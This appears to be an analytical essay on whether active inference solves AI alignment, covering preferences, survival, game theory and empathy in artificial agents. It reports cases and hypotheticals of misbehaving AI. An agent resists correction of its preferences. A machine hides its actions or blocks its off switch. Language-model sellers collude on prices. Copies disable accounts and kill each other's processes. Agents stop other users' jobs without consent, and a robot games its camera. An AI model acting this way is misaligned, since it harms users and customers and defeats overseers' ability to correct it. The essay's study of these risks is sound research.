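The theorem takes the loss as given and finds a prior to go with it, so it cannot explain where the loss came from or show that it is a good one. Behaviour alone is also not enough to identify both the prior and the loss. Suppose carrying an umbrella on a dry day has a loss of 1. Someone who thinks the chance of rain is 50% and assigns a loss of 3 to getting wet will carry one, and so will someone who thinks the chance is 10% and assigns a loss of 20. *What is value* also notes that the prior and loss function that explain a decision are not necessarily unique.

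Free-energy theorists sometimes state the theorem more broadly than this. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022) states that "for any pair of behaviours and preferences" some priors make the behaviour optimal. Without the condition of admissibility, this is too strong. Someone who wants only to save money has no reason to burn a banknote, whatever they believe about the weather. *Canonical neural networks perform active inference* keeps the condition and uses the theorem to argue that every network in a broad class implicitly minimises free energy under some generative model. If so, the result covers networks in that class trained on a harmful objective as well as those trained on a good one.

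Behaviour that is "optimal" in this sense can still be harmful. *The Active Inference Model of Coherence Therapy* applies the theorem to psychological disorders under the name "Bayes Optimal Pathology". A patient may reason soundly but behave harmfully because of a poor prior belief, so a therapist has reason to look for that belief. An auditor of AI systems has the harder job of telling mistaken beliefs from bad preferences. If a care robot grips patients too tightly, it may be indifferent to their pain, or it may believe that a firm grip comforts them. One test is to let it observe clear signs of pain. If the robot has good preferences and is only mistaken, it should loosen its grip once it has enough evidence, but an indifferent robot has no reason to.

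### Why not stay in a dark room?

Critics ask why agents that act to avoid surprise don't find a dark, silent room and stay there. Suppose an agent can either stay in the room, where it will certainly go hungry, or go out to look for food, which it finds 70% of the time. Measured against the agent's own forecast, the average surprise is zero if it stays and 0.611 nats if it goes out, because it can't be sure what it will find. An agent that wanted only to predict its observations would therefore stay in the room and starve.

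Defenders answer partly by appealing to preferences. If the agent expects to be fed with probability 0.95, staying in the dark room has a risk of 3.00 nats, compared with 0.32 for going out. Hunger is predictable in the room, but it is not what the agent expects for itself. Kulveit told Filan that without preferences an active inference system would explore a little and then try to make its environment more predictable, since the basic framework has no drive to do anything useful for survival.

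This answer works well for animals because evolution has already given them an appetite, but it does not work for every possible agent. An agent that expected to be hungry with probability 0.95 would assign a risk of 0.05 to staying and 1.50 to going out. It would stay where it was until it died, and it would be minimising expected free energy as correctly as the agent that went out to eat.

Curiosity, which the white paper calls "an existential imperative", is the other part of the answer. It explains why an agent would start exploring a bare room, but once the agent has learned everything about the room, curiosity gives it no further reason to move. Curiosity also doesn't make an agent considerate, because an agent can learn how an animal works by taking it apart as well as by watching it.

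Curiosity also follows less directly from minimising free energy than it seems to. When the agent at the window looks at the lawn, its belief about rain changes by 0.248 nats, averaged over what it might see. Ordinary free energy penalises this change as complexity, while expected free energy rewards it as information gain. Someone therefore has to choose a score for plans that rewards learning. In *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, Millidge (2021) describes work with colleagues on where expected free energy comes from. They proposed a different objective, the free energy of the expected future, which they considered more principled.

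### Does survival choose the goals?

The best reply to the orthogonality thesis from active inference is that an agent's preferences cannot be arbitrary, because they have to be compatible with its continued existence. Friston and colleagues argue that an intelligent system should seek observations that are characteristic of it, and so consistent with its survival, rather than maximise "some arbitrary state-dependent reward".

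*Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) gives this reply a formal basis. It states that any system that settles into a steady state will *appear* to explore and make decisions optimally, as measured by a loss function that comes from its own generative model. On this account, the conditions the system is usually found in determine what counts as a loss, so nobody needs to add a reward from outside.

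The reply does rule out some goals. A robot that is not waterproof and wants to live at the bottom of a lake will not do so for long. But the orthogonality thesis is about *almost* any goal, so a few exceptions do not refute it. To see how many goals survival excludes, split each outcome into two parts, whether the machine is still running ($r$) and what the rest of the world is like ($w$). The risk of a plan then splits as well:

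$$D[q(r)\,\|\,p(r)] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{q(r)}\big[D[q(w\mid r)\,\|\,p(w\mid r)]\big].$$

A need to survive constrains $p(r)$, the preference for running, but does not directly limit $p(w\mid r)$, the preference for what the world is like while the machine runs. The two agents that chose between A and B could both prefer to keep running with probability 0.999. If the plans are equally safe for the machines, this preference adds the same amount to every score, and the agents still choose opposite plans. Survival also helps with most goals, since a machine must be running to cure diseases or to spread them, so we can infer little about a machine's other goals from its preference for survival.

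If existence means only staying switched on, the requirement that an agent maintain its existence excludes few goals. A defender could say that an agent must also remain the kind of thing it is. But in the white paper, an agent's preferences define what kind of thing it is, so a machine built to flood lawns would maintain its existence by flooding lawns. On this reading the requirement excludes no goals, because every goal becomes part of the identity that the agent preserves.

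The need to survive could indirectly rule out a harmful goal if people noticed the harm and switched the machine off. This works only if people can find out and act in time, and the machine could also survive by hiding what it does or blocking access to the switch. A machine that needed people for electricity and repairs would have a reason to keep them alive, but that reason would not stop it from confining them.

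The steady-state result also applies only to systems that last. Engineers could build a guided missile whose preferred state is to be at its target, and it would minimise expected free energy until it exploded. Individual copies of harmful software need not last long either, if someone keeps making new ones.

### Preferences that people can read

The main advantage of active inference for alignment is still that an auditor can read preferences that a designer has written down. An auditor who opened the gardener's model would find wet grass given a preferred probability of 0.9, and would know what the machine was for without watching it work.

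The advantage shrinks as models grow. Bo Wen, a researcher at IBM, argues that in complex environments a long table of preference numbers is no easier to interpret than the weights of a neural network. Millidge and colleagues identify a related difficulty in active inference, which builds an agent's goals into its model of the world, whereas control as inference keeps the two strictly separate. This matters little in a small simulation that lists the preferences on their own. In a large model that learns most of its structure, an inspector may find it harder to tell the agent's beliefs from its preferences.

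*A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (Wen, 2025) proposes replacing the numbers in an agent's model with sentences. A large language model would write and revise statements about how states produce observations, how actions change states, what the agent prefers and what it initially believes. One sample preference is to keep solutions simple "with 95% confidence while satisfying all test cases". Agents would form a hierarchy, each receiving its preferences from the one above, with human values at the top. Each agent would assess its plans verbally in two ways, corresponding to the two mathematically equivalent forms of expected free energy, and would keep reasoning until the assessments agreed.

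Wen reports no experiments and acknowledges that the predictions "remain hypothetical". Wen plans to test the design on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles, and also measure how well agents respond to correction and whether their preferences drift. Until someone runs such tests, Wen's argument that readable preferences would make a system safer has no evidence to support it.

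The written preferences might not control what the agent does. Wen warns that AI systems trained on written principles may learn to produce safe-sounding statements that have little to do with their behaviour. The same could happen in Wen's design, because the language model both writes the preferences and interprets them for each plan. If the two verbal assessments contained the same mistake, their agreement would be weak reassurance. The design also allows a high-level agent that is stuck on a problem to create new agents with different preferences. Wen would put unchangeable safety constraints in the initial prompts, but someone would still have to check that the new agents' preferences complied with them.

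A preference can also be readable and still be the wrong one. Filan asked Kulveit about an agent that predicts it will see a cup and has a picture of a cup beside it. Looking at the picture should not count as success. Similarly, a cleaning robot that prefers to *see* a tidy room could hang a photograph of one in front of its camera. Its designer could define the preference over the room itself, but the robot would then act on whatever it believed about the room. Wen presents active inference as less prone to this kind of cheating than reinforcement learning, where it is called reward hacking. The equivalence results give little reason to expect that, since a badly chosen preference can encode the same mistake as a badly chosen reward.

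Wen also expects an agent's drive to minimise surprise to make it responsive to correction, but predicts that self-preservation may emerge without anyone programming it. These two expectations are in tension. Suppose the owners of the first agent in the example, which prefers A, want to swap its preferences so that it will carry out plan 2. They can read the two numbers and know exactly what to change. But the agent judges the swap by its current preferences, which give plan 2 a risk of 1.146 nats and plan 1 a risk of 0.037, so it has a reason to stop its owners.

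## Identical agents, scarce resources and strategic games

Suppose an agent's owners overcame its resistance to correction and gave all their agents the same preferences. According to the last of the six steps, these agents would cooperate. A commenter on Leventov's LessWrong post *Goal alignment without alignment on epistemology, ethics, and science is futile*, which argued that goal alignment would happen on its own, gave a reason to doubt that such agents would cooperate. If someone clones an agent and puts both copies where there are resources for only one, the copies have to compete. They have the same goals in a sense, the commenter wrote, "but they are not aligned even though they are identical". Leventov called this "a valid caveat" and said his post should have put more emphasis on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

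### Two copies and one battery

Two copies of a robot each give a probability of 0.9 to "I am charged" and 0.1 to "I am flat", and they have one battery between them. Each can see whether it is charged, so a plan's expected free energy is again just its risk. A copy that is sure of getting the battery has a risk of ln(1/0.9) = 0.105 nats. A copy that yields has a risk of ln(1/0.1) = 2.303. If both go for the battery and each wins half the time, the risk for each is

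$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} = 0.511.$$

Going for the battery is therefore better whatever the other copy does. (The risk formula favours uncertain forecasts, which flatters the contest a little. Without that credit it would cost 1.204 nats, still far less than yielding.)

A fight that damages nothing just allocates the battery at random, which is not much of a problem. Suppose instead that fights wreck the battery 40% of the time. Each copy then ends up charged after only 30% of fights, and the risk of fighting rises to 1.033. Both copies still fight, because yielding carries a risk of 2.303. Tossing a coin for the battery would lower the risk to 0.511 each, but neither copy could trust the other to honour the result, because the loser could cut its risk from 2.303 to 1.033 by fighting anyway.

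The copies agree about every fact, and each can predict the other by asking what it would do itself. This mutual understanding doesn't prevent conflict, because each correctly predicts that the other will fight.

### "I am charged" and "one of us is charged"

The copies' preferences are the same sentence, but "I" refers to a different robot in each. This makes "I am charged" a self-centred preference, one about what happens to the agent that holds it. An impersonal preference is about the world and doesn't depend on who holds it. "At least one of us is charged" is impersonal as far as these two robots are concerned, because "us" means the same pair whichever of them uses it. If both copies give that sentence a probability of 0.9 instead, their risks change as follows:

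| What happens | Risk for a copy that prefers "I am charged" | Risk for a copy that prefers "at least one of us is charged" |
|---|---|---|
| It takes the battery and the other yields | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| It yields and the other takes the battery | 2.303 | 0.105 |
| They fight, and fights do no damage | 0.511 | 0.105 |
| They fight, and fights wreck the battery 40% of the time | 1.033 | 0.311 |
| Both yield | 2.303 | 2.303 |

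With the impersonal preference, either division of the battery costs both copies 0.105, so neither has a reason to fight over who gets it.

"Shared preferences" can therefore mean either impersonal preferences or preferences about what happens to the agent itself. The last step of the argument requires the first kind, while the white paper mostly describes the second. The mathematics allows a designer to write impersonal preferences, but a machine that simply copied a person's preferences would get many self-centred ones. For example, if its owner wanted the last seat on a flight, the machine would want the seat for itself.

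An impersonal preference can also be a bad one. Two machines that both prefer a flooded town will cooperate well in flooding it.

Even with a good impersonal preference, the copies must decide which of them takes the battery. If they follow the same rule and cannot tell themselves apart, they may both reach for it or both hold back. When each reaches for it with probability $x$ and fights are as destructive as before, the chance that one of them ends up charged is $2x - 1.4x^2$, which peaks at only 71% when $x = 5/7$. A rule that uses a difference between them, such as "the lower serial number goes first", raises this chance to 100%.

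### Why the group's total can stay high

When both copies fight, each has minimised its own expected free energy given what the other does, and neither can lower its own risk by changing its plan alone. This is a Nash equilibrium. The copies' risks add up to 2.065 nats, about twice the 1.022 nats they would have totalled by tossing a coin and keeping to the result.

Hyland, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024) developed this into a general theory in *Free-Energy Equilibria*. In a free-energy equilibrium, no agent can lower its own objective by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. The paper proposes studying cooperation by comparing these equilibria with what the agents would do if they minimised their free energy jointly. Its authors include Da Costa and Kulveit, so researchers close to active inference have drawn the distinction that the six-step argument overlooks.

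Hyland (2026), in *A Computational Perspective on Incentives in Multi-Agent Systems*, gives the fullest account. The objective there adds a cost for departing from habit. In a game with a single round, agent $i$ chooses action $a$ with probability

$$\pi_i(a) \propto \pi_i^0(a)\,e^{\beta_i u_i(a)},$$

where $\pi_i^0$ is the agent's habit, $u_i(a)$ is the average utility of the action given how the others behave, and $\beta_i$ is how strongly utility outweighs habit. If the robots with the fragile battery have no habit either way, and utility is the logarithm of preference, each fights 74% of the time at $\beta = 1$, 97% at $\beta = 5$ and 99.9% at $\beta = 10$. Making the copies more rational makes them fight more.

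Hyland proves that as $\beta$ grows, equilibria of this kind approach Nash equilibria. At equilibrium, the utility an agent could gain by switching policy, multiplied by $\beta$, can't exceed the extra penalty for departing from habit. That penalty has a fixed upper limit, so as $\beta$ grows, the possible gain shrinks towards zero, its value at a Nash equilibrium. The proof assumes that the agents know the rules of the game, one another's utilities and one another's policies. These assumptions provide as much mutual predictability as the six-step argument could require, and they lead to Nash equilibrium, which may or may not be cooperative.

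Hyland's theory allows for concern for others. When the objective is split into parts, one part compares what an agent expects others to observe and do with what it would like them to observe and do. Hyland calls this part "social preferences" and mentions empathy and dislike of inequality as human examples. But its content depends on the agent's preferences, so it could equally be spite.

Designers could instead have the agents minimise the group's total free energy. This would stop the robots from wrecking the battery, but a simple total favours the agent with the most extreme preferences. If one copy gave "I am charged" a probability of 0.999 instead of 0.9, its being flat would contribute 6.9 nats to the total instead of 2.3. A group choosing which robot to charge would then always choose that one. Someone has to decide how to weigh one agent's nats against another's, because minimising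 free energy doesn't determine the weights.

Other researchers define a free energy for the group itself. Bouchaffra, Ykhlef and colleagues (2026), in *A Collective Variational Principle Unifying Bayesian Inference, Game Theory, and Thermodynamics*, link the stationary points of a collective free energy to approximate Nash equilibria. *Coalition Free Energy and Adaptive Precision in Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2026) treats each agent's negative free energy as its utility, and defines the collective free energy separately, over the coalitions agents might form. These papers usefully connect active inference with game theory, but a collective quantity that settles at Nash equilibria can settle at an outcome where both robots fight.

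Many games also have several equilibria, and agents may settle into a bad one. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (2025), which applies Hyland's concept to society, warns of equilibria in which a few agents control the others to their detriment. It describes shared narratives as fundamental to reaching better equilibria, but leaves for future work what makes an equilibrium desirable and how incentives could steer a society towards it.

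### Twins in the prisoner's dilemma

The most encouraging result for identical agents comes from *An analytical model of active inference in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Demekas, Heins and Klein, 2023). Two active inference agents play the game repeatedly. Each receives 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 4 if it defects against a cooperator and 1 if it cooperates with a defector. The model uses these payoffs as log preferences, so defecting is 1 nat better for an agent whatever its partner does, but mutual defection is 1 nat worse for each agent than mutual cooperation. Neither agent gives any weight to the other's payoff.

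The agents start with the same beliefs, learn at the same rate and always take the action with the lower expected free energy. Each agent looks one round ahead and learns from experience what result tends to follow its own action, given how the previous round went.

At first each agent thinks its partner equally likely to cooperate or defect, so both defect. As they keep defecting, each learns that defection leads to mutual defection. Under the formula that Demekas and colleagues use, an agent switches to cooperating once it thinks there is less than about a 14% chance that its partner will cooperate when it defects. The agent has never tried cooperating, so it is still uncertain of the result, and it expects an average payoff of 2, which is no better than mutual defection. It switches only because the formula's risk term favours uncertain forecasts.

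Because the agents are identical and choose without randomness, they always make the same move. Each therefore learns that cooperating brings mutual cooperation and defecting brings mutual defection. After alternating between the two for a while, they cooperate from then on.

However, the agents have not come to care about each other. Demekas and colleagues took an agent that had learned to cooperate, switched off its learning and paired it with a partner that moved at random. The agent cooperated after rounds in which both had made the same move and defected after all other rounds, a strategy known as Pavlov or "win-stay, lose-shift".

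Cooperation was also fragile when one agent learned faster than the other. The faster agent tried cooperating first, while its partner was still defecting. It got the worst payoff, which made it less likely to try again, while the slower agent got the best payoff and became more likely to keep defecting. Some of these pairs later happened to cooperate in the same round and recovered, but others defected for the rest of the simulation. Pairs with similar learning rates usually did better, though the pattern was irregular. Some randomness in the agents' choices helped more pairs escape mutual defection.

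The pairs that failed had the same preferences and initial beliefs as the pairs that succeeded, but differed in timing. This gives little reason to expect people and machines to cooperate, since they are unlikely to learn at the same speed.

The result also seems to conflict with the later simulations by Albarracin and colleagues, in which agents that gave no weight to their partner's payoff mostly defected, even when they had learned to predict the partner. The difference is probably due to what the agents predict. The later agents forecast their partner's next move from past rounds, so the forecast does not depend on the move they are considering, and defecting always looks better. The twins learned a link between their own move and the outcome, which existed because they were twins.

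### Hunting a stag

In some games, the players want the same result and the only obstacle is trust. For example, two hunters can each go after a stag or a hare. A hunter can catch a hare alone, and it is worth 3 nats. If both hunt the stag, each gets 4, but a hunter who goes after it alone gets 1. Hunting the stag is therefore the better choice only for a hunter who thinks the other will join in with a probability above two-thirds. Two hunters who are less confident than that will both hunt hares, and each will get 1 nat less than they could have.

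The stag hunt therefore has two Nash equilibria, where both hunters go after the stag or both hunt hares. *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions* (Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré, 2024) models active inference agents in games with several equilibria. Each agent keeps separate beliefs about the internal states of every other agent and uses them to plan. The paper uses the expected free energy of the whole group to map which starting points lead to which equilibrium, and finds that the group's expected free energy is "not necessarily minimised".

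The white paper's proposal works best in a stag hunt. If the hunters can share their beliefs, a hunter can tell the others that it is going after the stag, and with these payoffs it gains nothing by lying. Predicting others also helps in tasks where no agent gains from a clash. In *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025), agents that modelled one another's beliefs avoided collisions and duplicated less work than agents that did not. If two self-centred robots were competing for one battery, the same abilities would only help each robot predict the conflict.

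### Copies that make the same choice

Companies run many copies of one trained network, so language-model agents give some idea of what happens when near-identical agents meet, although they are not active inference agents. Similarity causes trouble even when the agents' interests barely conflict. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had groups of 50 GPT agents choose between two roads. When the researchers added one sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty, and average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes.

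This was not even a Nash equilibrium, since any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Presumably each agent considered how others would respond to the tip, but not that many of them would reason exactly as it did. Agents from two other model families shifted in the same direction but did not all choose the same road. In mixed groups, people increasingly took the road the agents avoided. With 15 agents and 5 people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the people's averaged 44.

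Giving each copy a different label, like the robots' serial numbers, can help a great deal. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose between resources and could complete up to eight jobs. Groups running the model Sol completed 6.00 jobs on average when their prompts contained no number, 5.12 when all nine agents saw the same number, and 7.25 when each saw a different one. Gemini's averages were 5.04, 5.50 and 7.25. The different numbers hardly changed how often agents chose the more popular resource overall, but they spread those choices more evenly among the groups. Haiku chose the same resource in every condition.

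Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes language-model agents that played the repeated prisoner's dilemma and could talk to one another. They all settled on the same strategy, then all defected at the same time. Similar agents can cooperate, as the twins do, but they can also defect together.

When copies do cooperate, it may be at people's expense. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a market as competing sellers, each told to maximise its own profit. Sellers with a private channel explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and those with no direct channel still matched prices to the penny through a public listings board. The sellers had found an equilibrium that was good for them and bad for their customers.

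Anthropic also gave three copies of one model incompatible tasks. Each had to move the same software to a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Agents assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and responded by disabling accounts and running scripts that killed the others' processes. Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, whereas most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. The copies were identical in every episode, so being identical can't explain why some models made peace. Anthropic suspects the outcome depended on whether a model considered what the others were trying to do, and whether it knew when to stop and defer to a human.

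### One agent for everyone or one each

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared the two arrangements directly. In one, a single "coordinator" agent served every user. In the other, each user had a separate agent running the same model, and the agents could message one another. The users wanted different things from one limited resource, but reasonable compromises were available. Across 77 scenarios in four settings, teams did worse than the coordinator in every setting. Three of the settings gave these averages for two of Anthropic's models:

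| Setting | Measure | Opus 5, team | Opus 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Programmers sharing a queue before a release | Value of merged fixes, as a share of the best plan | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Patients sharing a fully booked clinic | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

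In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip for which one user had made a special request. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did.

Both arrangements used the same model, so differences in training do not explain the teams' failures. But the coordinator had the advantage of seeing every request in one place and having no rival users to be loyal to. Much of the teams' trouble came from poor coordination rather than conflict. With the shared budget, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Among the personal assistants, someone had nearly always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had it in view only 47–67% of the time. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 episodes and blocked the order until the agent had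 read its messages, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% when rerun without the change.

More communication was not always better, either. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams whose agents could not message one another did 11.5 points better than teams whose agents could. The agents without messaging still had shared patient notes to work from.

GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or cut back other users' computing jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode, while Opus 5 agents never did. These counts come from an AI judge that the researchers had not checked against human judgement. Episodes with such interference usually had a higher total score than others in the same scenario, so a higher total does not show that every member of the group was treated fairly.

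The most successful remedies gave the agents a common standard. In the clinic, telling every agent how to handle urgent patients raised Opus 5 teams to 95.3% and Sonnet 5 teams to 91.8%, well above their coordinators. In the programmers' queue, teams reached 97% with both models when every agent knew the release manager's order of priority and a team lead began by dropping the least important fix. Opus 5 agents that knew the order did about as well without the lead. Knowing the order changed each agent's goal from getting its own user's fix in to something closer to getting the most valuable fixes in, much as the robots' second preference replaced "I" with "one of us". But Paliskara and colleagues warn that strangers' agents in a shared workspace may have no team lead and no agreed guidance.

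## Understanding another agent and caring about it

Agents that meet as strangers, with no team lead or agreed guidance, have to rely on what they can work out about one another. In the white paper, Friston and colleagues expect a lot from this kind of understanding. They turn to sympathy almost as soon as they begin discussing alignment, and argue that existing AI collaborates poorly because it cannot take anyone else's perspective. They write that shared generative models would "effectively equip AI with a theory of mind", which is the ability to represent what someone else believes and wants, even when one knows the belief is false.

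### What a confidence trickster lacks

A scammer phones a pensioner, pretends to be from her bank, and tells her that thieves are emptying her account. He has to predict what she will do, and he could learn to do that from earlier calls without knowing why people behave that way. He does better if he can also take her perspective. She believes the caller is honest, and she wants to keep her savings safe. He understands her preferences but gives them no weight in his own plans. He knows how much she would hate to lose the money, and he uses that to hurry her.

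Suppose a phone scammer gains 2 nats from a successful fraud and his target loses 5, while he loses 1 if the fraud fails because she may call the police. If he understands her badly and succeeds 20% of the time, he expects to lose 0.4 nats per call, so he has no reason to phone. If he understands her well and succeeds 80% of the time, he expects to gain 1.4 nats per call, so understanding her better makes the fraud worth trying.

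Suppose his plan gives her outcomes a weight of $\lambda$ and his own a weight of $1-\lambda$. At an 80% success rate she expects to lose 4 nats, so he will leave her alone only if $4\lambda > 1.4(1-\lambda)$, which means $\lambda$ must be above about 0.26. His skill at prediction and perspective-taking does not determine that weight.

The white paper's definition of sympathetic intelligence covers shared understanding but not goodwill. The trickster and the pensioner meet it during their phone call, because they coordinate well enough to transfer the money.

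### How an agent models someone else

The white paper suggests that theory of mind comes from sharing a model, but Riddhi Pitliya, who co-wrote it, later helped to build theory of mind by keeping models separate. In *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, Pitliya and four colleagues at VERSES gave an agent separate beliefs about its own position, the world, the other agent's position, and what the other agent believes about the world. The agent can predict what the other will see by combining the other's position with its own picture of the world. It can also predict what the other expects to see by using the other's picture instead, and deception relies on the difference between these two predictions.

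To plan, the agent first considers what the other agent might do, given the other's beliefs and goals. For each possibility, it works out how the world would change, simulates its own actions, and predicts what both agents would then observe. It repeats this up to three steps ahead.

Pitliya and colleagues tested the method on a grid of nine squares. In one task, two agents started in opposite corners and had to swap places, but would get permanently stuck if they met. Without theory of mind, both took the shortest route and got stuck in the centre. When one agent had theory of mind, it expected the other to cross the centre and went around it. In the other task, both agents knew of an apple in one corner, and other squares might also have apples. Without theory of mind, both went for the known apple, and one got nothing. An agent with theory of mind left that apple to the other, explored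 a different corner and found one.

The agent scored its plans only by its own preferences. Concern for the other agent was neither designed in nor emergent. The agent avoided the collision because getting stuck would have kept it from its own corner, and it gave up the apple because it expected the other agent to take it. By the same reasoning, an agent that was sure of getting there first would take the apple, however hungry the other was. Each task also had a solution that suited both agents, which makes the behaviour look kinder than it is. Pitliya and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested directly conflicting goals. They also told the agent what the other wanted, and they report illustrative runs rather than averages over many.

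An agent can instead reuse its own model, in effect working out what it would want in the other's position. *Active Inference With Empathy Mechanism for Socially Behaved Artificial Agents* (Matsumura, Esaki and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach to control mobile robots. As Albarracin and colleagues describe it, the robot simulates the other's perspective with a model that has the same structure as its own, and can then choose actions that lower the other's expected free energy. For example, it might give way in a corridor even though this delays it. Pitliya and colleagues object that the method is specific to navigation, because it relies on a standard model of crowds in which walkers push forward and repel one another.

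Matsumura's robots take others into account only because the designers included the other agent's free energy in the robot's plan. The robot uses the simulation to work out what would help the other agent. If the designers reversed the sign of the free-energy term, the robot would use the same simulation to work out how to get in the way.

### Concern as a number

Albarracin and colleagues, whose simulations of the prisoner's dilemma showed that prediction alone did not produce cooperation, made this term adjustable. Their agents score each action by

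$$G_{\text{social}} = (1-\lambda)\,G_{\text{self}} + \lambda\,G_{\text{other}},$$

where the two terms on the right are simply expected payoffs with the sign reversed. A player gets 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, 5 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating with a defector. If an agent thinks its partner will cooperate with probability $q$, then cooperating instead of defecting costs the agent $1+q$ and benefits the partner by $4-q$. Looking one round ahead, it therefore does better by its own score to cooperate when

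$$5\lambda > 1+q.$$

The agent needs a weight of only 0.2 to cooperate with a partner that is certain to defect, but 0.4 with one that is certain to cooperate, because cheating a cooperator gains the agent more and harms the victim less. An agent with a weight of 0.3 would therefore cooperate with a partner it expected to defect and cheat one it expected to cooperate. If it gets better at predicting which partners will cooperate, it will cheat those partners more reliably.

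The agents also infer what their partners are like. Each agent keeps many guesses about its partner, and each guess specifies how inclined the partner is to cooperate, how much it reciprocates, how consistently it behaves, and how much weight it gives to others. The agent relies more on guesses that predict the partner's moves well. The agents are therefore inferring their partners' values, including how much they care about others, which is more than most theory-of-mind models attempt.

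This learning was a poor substitute for concern. With a cooperative partner, it helped most when the agent already had a weight of 0.4, but raised mutual cooperation only from 46.9% to 52.8%.

The designers built concern into these agents too, which left them open to exploitation. An agent with a concern weight of 0.6 played 100 rounds against a partner that always defected. It predicted the defections almost perfectly but kept cooperating, and it earned nothing while its partner earned 5 per round.

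Albarracin and colleagues suggest letting the weight change with experience, so that an agent could withdraw its concern from a partner that exploits it. They accept that this would not guarantee good behaviour, because learning when it is useful to model others does not determine what the agent uses the model for. Conditional concern is also risky in a machine that looks after people. A patient with dementia may never reciprocate, and may hit out at a care robot, but should not get worse care as a result.

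They also suggest that selection across generations could shape the weight. With these payoffs, selection could easily favour less concern. Against an empathic agent, a self-interested agent earns about 5 per round, while another empathic agent earns about 3. Against a self-interested agent, another self-interested agent earns 1 and an empathic one earns almost nothing. So if all agents are equally likely to meet, selection favours self-interest, even though a population of empathic agents would be better off. Empathic agents could still spread if they mostly met one another.

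An agent can also cooperate more because it plans further ahead, without caring more about its partner. Against a partner that copied its previous move, an agent with a weight of 0.3 cooperated in 47% of rounds when it planned one round ahead and 95% when it planned two. It behaved like a shopkeeper who is honest because customers come back. Such cooperation is useful, but it doesn't protect people whom the agent will never meet again or who cannot retaliate.

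Albarracin and colleagues grant that any design separating predicting a partner from valuing the partner's outcomes should give the same results, with or without active inference. They think active inference adds a way to measure the agent's preferences, the partner's welfare and the value of information in the same units. This makes it easy to write down how much an agent cares about someone, but a designer still has to choose the amount.

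### Could understanding turn into caring?

An agent that uses its own model to understand others might come to care about them without being designed to, if it cannot fully distinguish them from itself. Friston and Frith's songbirds used one model for both singing and listening, and it did not represent whose song it was. If a robot likewise used a single representation of "low battery" for itself and for other robots, seeing another robot low on power would activate the same state that normally sends it to find a charger, and it might fetch power for the other. Minimising free energy gives some reason to expect this sharing, because it favours simple models, and one representation of a low battery is simpler than two.

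People seem to understand others partly by using their own thoughts and feelings to imagine being in another person's position. *The Projective Consciousness Model* draws on this theory and reports preliminary simulations of empathy in active inference. Another person's distress can also be distressing in itself, which psychologists call emotional contagion.

But the robot is mistaken about whose battery is flat, and good inference corrects mistakes. Suppose it starts with even odds that the flat battery is its own, and each trip to the charger gives it evidence that is three times as probable if the battery belongs to the other robot. The probability that the battery is its own falls to 25% after one trip, 10% after two and 4% after three. The extra label "mine" or "yours" makes the model more complex, but better predictions soon outweigh the added complexity. A designer could fix the connection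 so that experience cannot weaken it, but then the concern would come from the designer rather than from inference.

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, came close to testing this idea. They used reinforcement learning, not active inference, but in their simplest task they defined an agent's discomfort as the surprise of its energy level under a preferred distribution, which gave high energy a probability of 0.95 and low energy 0.05. The task was based on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent had all the food, and at each step it could eat or pass food to a partner that had none. In a harder version, it had to fetch the food from one end of a corridor and carry it to the partner at the other.

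Each agent's energy level produced an outward expression, rather like a face. The agent with the food learned to read expressions by practising on its own, and then used this skill to read its partner's. In some conditions, Yoshida and Man also added half the partner's estimated discomfort to the agent's own. In the corridor, both agents survived for the following average number of steps over 20 runs:

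| What the agent with the food could do | After learning to read expressions | Without learning to read them |
|---|---|---|
| See its reading of the partner's need, but not feel it | 342 | 295 |
| Feel half of the partner's estimated need, but not see it | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,812 | 1,182 |

The agent in the first row used its own hunger to understand its partner's, as the argument for emergence requires, but it still did not learn to share. Sharing appeared when the designers added the partner's discomfort to the agent's own. Agents that felt their partner's need but could not read it accurately kept their partners alive longer than agents that read it accurately but did not feel it. However, results for the agents that felt the need varied widely, and the effect did not appear in the simpler task.

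In a third environment, both agents could move around, but an accident could leave either one unable to move until its partner fed it. Both used the same trained network, and each stood to gain if they regularly rescued each other. Even so, they learned to help only when each felt part of the other's need.

In an earlier paper, Man and other researchers argued that artificial empathy without feeling encourages sociopathic behaviour, and that safe AI needs to be vulnerable as well as fully empathic (Christov-Moore, Reggente et al., 2023). Yoshida and Man's results support the part about empathy. Vulnerability alone was not enough in their experiments, since some agents let their partners starve even though every agent could run out of energy.

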